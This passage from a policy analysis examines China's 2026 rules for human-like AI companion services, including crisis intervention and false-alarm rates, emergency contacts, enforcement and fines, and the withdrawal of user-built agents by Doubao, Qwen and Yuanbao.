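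Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected that suddenly bringing another person into a sensitive conversation could make things worse, because the user thought it was private. Singer and Sheehan, who reported his objection, also called the requirement logistically complicated. A boy may have chosen an AI because he could not bear to tell a person. If a stranger appears, he learns while in distress that other people can read what he wrote, and he may close the app. Other users who hear about it may stop mentioning such thoughts, and the provider would then be unable to detect them.

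The objection is strongest against a takeover without warning. A provider could explain the procedure when the user registers and, in a crisis, have the AI say that a trained person is available and ask whether he would like to talk to them. If he refused, the AI would keep offering a helpline. This respects his privacy but gives up the main advantage of a compulsory takeover, that it also reaches people who would refuse. Many people would accept the intrusion when there is an immediate threat to life, but a compulsory takeover in response to a vague remark seems likely to do more harm than good.

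A takeover also depends on the skill of the person who performs it, and the draft does not require psychological training for these staff. Daum's objection would be even stronger if an untrained content moderator, reading from a script, took over from a gentle AI companion.

The CAC and its partners dropped the requirement for a human to take over the conversation from the final rules, though a provider may still bring one in. Article 13 now requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures", such as providing help, and to promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The privacy problem remains, because a call to the user's mother may feel like a greater betrayal than a message from a stranger.

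### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms are a bigger problem when detecting danger than when detecting minors, because far fewer users are in danger than are under 18. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are in serious danger in a given month. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

The detector finds 900 of the users in danger and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 safe users, or 9,990 people, so only about one in twelve of its 10,890 alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand safe users while still catching those 900.

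If each alarm led to a 20-minute takeover, staff would spend 3,630 hours a month on takeovers. That would require about 24 full-time employees working 150 hours a month each, plus more to cover night shifts and the many conversations that would last longer. A big technology company could afford this, but a start-up with a popular app might not.

Sending every alarm straight to a relative would save the company money, but it would be worse for users. Nearly 10,000 families would hear that someone they love may be in danger when nothing is wrong. A girl whose parents got one frightening call about a story she was writing might never confide in the app again, even if she later needed help.

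A second check would remove most of the false alarms. Suppose trained staff review the 10,890 alarms, confirming 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. They would alert contacts about 810 people in danger and roughly 500 who are not. But the service would miss 190 people in danger instead of 100, and employees would have read almost 11,000 private conversations. Asking the user a direct question first would be less intrusive, though some people in danger would deny it.

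Both texts limit the suicide trigger to users who clearly express an intention, which reduces false alarms but misses people who only hint. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a call to a relative. A provider can send a message with a helpline number on much weaker signs, because an unneeded message does little harm.

False alarms about money are less frightening but more common, because older people mention large sums when they buy a refrigerator, help a granddaughter with a deposit or lend money to a brother. A daughter who received an alert each time would soon ignore them, and her mother might resent having her spending reported. Here too the companion could first ask a question, for example whether the mother has called her grandson on his usual number. Calling that number would have exposed the scams in Huangshi and Minhou if the real grandson had answered.

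### When the contact is the danger

An alert protects the user only if the person who receives it will help. An 80-year-old widow, for example, might have named her son as her emergency contact when he set up the app for her. If she tells the AI companion that he has taken her bank card and shouts at her when she asks for it, Article 13 of the draft would require the provider to notify him, because her property is in danger. He would learn that she had complained about him, and he could take away her device too.

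The final rules have the same flaw when the loss is major, because they require the provider to contact the guardian or emergency contact, with no exception for one who is causing the harm. A similar problem arises when a victim names a trusted fraudster as the emergency contact. For example, a woman who believes she is engaged to a tycoon may well list the number he gave her.

Children are in a harder position because they cannot choose their guardians, and the alert may go to a parent who is hurting them. The Law on the Protection of Minors allows any organisation that discovers a violation of a child's rights to report it to the police, civil affairs or education authorities. A provider could use that law to involve the authorities, but neither version of the rules calls for this, and a nervous company may prefer to contact the guardian because the rules mention that step.

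Letting adults name two contacts, and change them without telling either, would solve part of this problem. Before sending an alert about money, the provider could show the widow whom it planned to call and let her choose someone else. If a life is at risk and the usual contact appears to be the cause, it could call the emergency services instead. The AI would sometimes misjudge the contact, because people also accuse their children unfairly when they are angry or confused. But the provider could contact someone else first without deciding whether the son is guilty.

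Neither text limits what the alert may contain, which matters as much as who receives it. A message asking a daughter to call her mother at once may be enough to stop a fraud, and it reveals very little. A copy of the conversation could expose months of private thoughts, and the provider could not undo the disclosure if it had been wrong to trust the daughter.

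## How the rules are enforced and how companies have responded

Under the final rules, officials get most of their information about a service from the company that runs it. So if a companion app failed to warn a widow's daughter while a fraudster emptied the widow's account, the regulator might not learn of it for months.

### What reaches the regulator

A provider must assess its own service and send the report to its provincial cyberspace office. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 22 requires this when a provider launches a human-like AI service or adds such a function, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A risk to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment, as does a notice from a provincial or national office.

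Popular apps easily exceed the user thresholds. ByteDance's Maoxiang had roughly 3.9 million monthly users in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, which is 39 times the monthly threshold. Smaller services must report at launch. But the final rules have no transitional clause, so an app that opened in 2024 and has 60,000 monthly users may not have to report until it adds a function or receives a notice. Article 21 of the draft would also have required an assessment if a service might affect individuals' rights or lacked safety measures. This would have covered a small app with no minor mode.

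The report must give the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. It must also describe the protections for minors and older people, and how the provider handles crises and complaints. The age figures are only as accurate as the provider's age checks, because a child using a parent's account counts as an adult. The number of accounts moved to minor mode would be more informative, but the rules do not specifically require it.

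Provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year and may inspect a company on site. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises that providers must submit the report before launch, but the rules don't require them to wait for approval, as the blog post *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026) pointed out. A written review can show that an app has no minor mode, but it is unlikely to show that a character in minor mode will agree to be a 13-year-old's boyfriend, because finding that out requires testing the app.

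App stores come closest to controlling entry to the market. Before listing a human-like AI app, they must verify its assessment and its algorithm filing. The filing is a separate registration under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and officials recheck it every year. Stores can refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. But checking that the paperwork exists doesn't show whether the protections work, and a talking toy with built-in software may never go through an app store.

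The draft would have given officials some information sooner. Its Article 23 required providers to report any major safety problem they found with a user to the authorities, whereas the final rules require them only to act on major risks in their services and keep records. The draft's yearly review also expressly covered the audits of minors' data, which the final text's article on the review does not mention.

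### Fines and suspension

Both texts first refer to penalties in other laws. The penalties below apply where those laws set none.

| Situation | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | Warning or public criticism, and an order to correct | The same, and officials may halt new registrations or other related services |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious breach | Order to suspend the service | Order to stop the service, with a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
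| Danger to life or health, with harmful consequences | No separate penalty | Possible fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The fines are low because the text is a departmental rule. In 2021 the State Council capped the fines that such rules can introduce at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for breaches that endanger life and health and cause harm. The CAC and its partners set both maximum fines at these limits.

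These sums are tiny for a large company. Tencent, which runs the AI assistant Yuanbao, had revenue of about 660 billion yuan in 2024, or the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan roughly every ten seconds. That fine is also small for a single companion app. Maoxiang's subscription costs 25 yuan a month, so 8,000 monthly subscriptions would cover it. If 1% of its 3.9 million users subscribed, they would pay that much in about six days.

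Providers that fail to protect minors can face much larger fines, because the State Council's regulations on minors allow fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in the most serious cases. No comparable regulation covers older users, so a provider that ignored its duties to them under Article 15 would probably face only the smaller fines, unless it also broke privacy or consumer law.

Suspension is the stronger threat. A company whose only product is a companion app would lose its income at once. An order against a general assistant might affect only its characters, but an app store could remove the whole app. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, according to The Next Web, so ByteDance would probably not want to risk losing the whole app over one feature.

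Officials may hesitate to close a service because closure would hurt its most dependent users first. Stopping new registrations avoids that problem, since it limits the company's growth but lets existing users keep their companions. Officials can also do this early, before they have proof of serious harm.

They can also summon a company's managers, as they did before these rules existed. In June 2025, the Shanghai cyberspace office summoned the companion app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reported. By July 2026, Zhumengdao had one of the more detailed minor modes, with separate settings for three age groups. The summons may have contributed to this, although the new rules also gave the company a reason to develop such a mode.

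### What the large assistants withdrew

Xinhua reported on 15 July that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had suspended their "AI agent features". The companies had mainly withdrawn characters and helpers that users built themselves, rather than software that books tickets or writes code. According to 杨, users could set an agent's personality, rules and profession, and each agent kept its own conversation history. Some agents were virtual lovers, and others recreated people who had died. The ordinary chat functions continued.

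| Service | What stopped | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | The section for user-built agents | 30 June |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Human-like and user-built agents, then other agent services | 10 July, then 15 July |
| Miaoshi (NetEase Cloud Music) | The whole app | 14 July |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | User-built agents | 15 July |

The dates come from The Next Web. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people lost a companion. ByteDance last published a count in 2024, reporting more than 8 million agents on Doubao, but many of those were presumably tools or abandoned experiments.

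Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance explained the decision to Caixin, which published *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) two days after the notices to users. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) attributed both withdrawals to the new rules and said Alibaba's would last until the company could work out how to comply. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* reports that the platforms publicly said they had no time to complete the safety assessments, but it quotes no such statement. The timing suggests that the rules probably prompted the withdrawals, though a penalty under them could not have caused Tencent's, which came two weeks before they took effect.

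### Users who lost a companion

Doubao users could still read their old conversations until 15 October, and ByteDance advised them to take screenshots or export the text. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gave the same deadline for Qwen, but The Next Web and Sixth Tone later reported that only Doubao offered this continued access. According to The Next Web, Qwen's users lost their conversations when the agents shut down.

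The final rules require providers to let users copy their chat history and to announce a closure in advance, but they set no minimum notice period. Qwen removed its human-like agents five days before the rules took effect. A copy of the chat history is also a poor substitute for the companion. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, where they had to build a new character without the old one's memory.

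Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a virtual boyfriend on ByteDance's Doubao over more than a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, so the rules would have let ByteDance keep offering her the character. Just Security found users on the social platform Rednote mourning characters modelled on dead relatives or partners. Some parents of small children, however, were relieved.

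The withdrawals also partly undid the decision to let older users have simulated relatives, since a widow who had built a copy of her husband on Doubao still lost access to it. If she depended on those conversations, ending them suddenly could hurt her more than letting them continue. ByteDance could have blocked new characters and kept existing ones running for adults with reminders and alerts, but it would have had to build those functions.

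### Companion apps after 15 July

Most dedicated companion apps stayed open, and some gained users from Doubao and Qwen. The day after the rules took effect, Beijing Daily published a test of several companion apps. EVE had limited access to adults and required identity verification at login. MoMood asked for a name and identity number from anyone who claimed to be 18. Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao still let the reporter register and start using them without immediate verification. Some minors wrote online that nothing had changed for them.

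Maoxiang and Zhumengdao had added the two-hour reminder. Xingye closed its minor mode from 22:00 to 6:00. In Maoxiang's minor mode, the reporter saw an English tutor and a physics teacher, but opening either conversation produced a message that the function was unavailable. Children are safe while they stay in a mode that offers almost nothing, but they have a strong reason to leave it.

Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the platform "may" require age verification. Minor mode was off unless a user or guardian turned it on or the user identified herself as underage. These were early findings, and companies may have tightened their checks since. Sixth Tone reported on 21 July that several apps receiving former Doubao and Qwen users had begun to require identity verification.

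EVE's approach reduces the company's work because it no longer has to design characters for children. But Article 14 requires a minor mode and makes no exception for adults-only services. If a 15-year-old gets in with her mother's identity number, the company needs a way to recognise that she is a minor and decide how to respond. Closing her account would keep her from a virtual partner, but it could also cut her off during a crisis.

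Newspapers carried out these tests, and provincial offices could repeat them with few resources. An inspector could register as an adult, mention school and a thirteenth birthday, and record whether the app reacts. The inspector could also pose as a 75-year-old about to send her savings to a stranger, to test the duty to contact someone about a major loss. A review of minor mode would not cover that duty. A 2026 campaign to clean up minors' online environment, which Zhumengdao cited when it promised to improve its age checks, gives officials some occasion to run such tests. The first yearly review of assessment reports may not finish until July 2027.

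### Toys and devices for older people

The rules do not exempt physical products. A doll that chats with a five-year-old every night about her day probably offers continuous emotional interaction, so its maker would need a guardian's consent. The doll could not call itself her little sister, because that would make it a virtual relative. The final rules let providers give the two-hour reminder in conversation, so the doll would not need a screen for pop-ups.

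Protections for older people depend largely on how a company markets its product. A company that sells a smart speaker as a companion for people living alone would probably have to collect an emergency contact and respond when the owner describes a scam. A company could avoid these duties by advertising only weather and music, even if it knew that people like Chen Xiulan, the retired teacher in Changchun, used the speaker for company. Regulators would have to consider how people use the device as well as how it is advertised.

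### The missing standard

A planned standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, could make these duties easier to follow by giving companies a test to pass. The rules took effect before work on supporting standards was finished. In July, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still listed those standards among the work ahead, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

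Xin Yanyan, the Fudan researcher, argued in August that the principles still had to be turned into product requirements that engineers can carry out and auditors can check. For example, the rules require "effective measures" to identify minors. A standard could specify 200 test conversations, half by testers posing as children, and set the minimum share of "children" that an app must catch and the maximum share of "adults" that it may wrongly flag. Companies might train their systems to pass those conversations, so the testers would need to change them regularly. A standard could also give examples of excessive dependence, but Xin also asked how far a platform may intervene against an adult's wishes, which is not a technical question.

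### Whether vague duties made companies withdraw too much

The best evidence that companies removed more than the rules required is that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao took down copywriting and study tools along with virtual lovers. Most of these tools fell outside the final rules and needed no safety assessment.

A company may have good reason to remove a tool that is almost certainly lawful. Suppose a study helper earns 10,000 yuan a year, and the company's lawyers put the chance that it breaks the rules at 1%. If a breach led to a suspension order that cost the company 5 million yuan, the expected loss would be 50,000 yuan, five times the helper's annual income. If the only risk were a fine of 100,000 yuan, the expected loss would be 1,000 yuan and the company would keep the helper. The company ignores the loss to pupils who liked the helper, because it doesn't bear that loss. The threat of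 suspension makes the rules effective, but when their wording is vague, it can also lead companies to remove lawful tools.

User-built characters are also hard to check. A moderator can review a video once, but *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* notes that a character gives different answers to every user and may change after thirty exchanges. Even if a user could take the conversation in only three directions at each turn, thirty turns would allow about 206 trillion conversations, far too many to review in advance. But a provider only has to monitor the conversations that take place, and their number grows in proportion to use. Software makes this practical, though it can miss a study helper that slowly becomes a child's confidant.

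It is also unclear who is responsible for these characters, because one person writes the character, a platform publishes it and another company may supply the model. 董 and 汪 criticised the final rules for leaving the regulated parties' position unclear and proposed separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If platforms knew which failures they would be responsible for, they could keep more characters online.

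The CAC responds that the rules leave room for innovation. Its officials promised "prudent and tiered regulation" and a balance between development and security, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The final rules encourage companionship for older people and care for children, exclude ordinary tools, and call for moderation staff and technology suited to a service's type, size and users. They also encourage companies to test products in a "sandbox", a controlled environment for new technology. Companies had three months between the publication of the final rules and the date they took effect, and the December draft had already announced most of the duties.

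The exclusion of ordinary tools is the most convincing part of this answer. The tiers are less convincing because, apart from the user thresholds and the special rules for minors, the text seldom specifies which duties are lighter for a low-risk service. Article 28 does not guarantee that a company will avoid penalties if something goes wrong with a product it tested in the sandbox. Some companies continued to warn that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

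The withdrawals also do not prove that the rules' vagueness was to blame. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* argues that user-built agents never made much money, and that the rules gave the platforms a plausible reason to drop them. ByteDance's decision to keep Maoxiang fits this explanation, since Maoxiang faces the same vague duties but sells subscriptions. The blog post suggests watching whether the copywriting and study agents return. If the platforms keep them offline even after clear standards arrive, the cost of complying was probably not the main obstacle.
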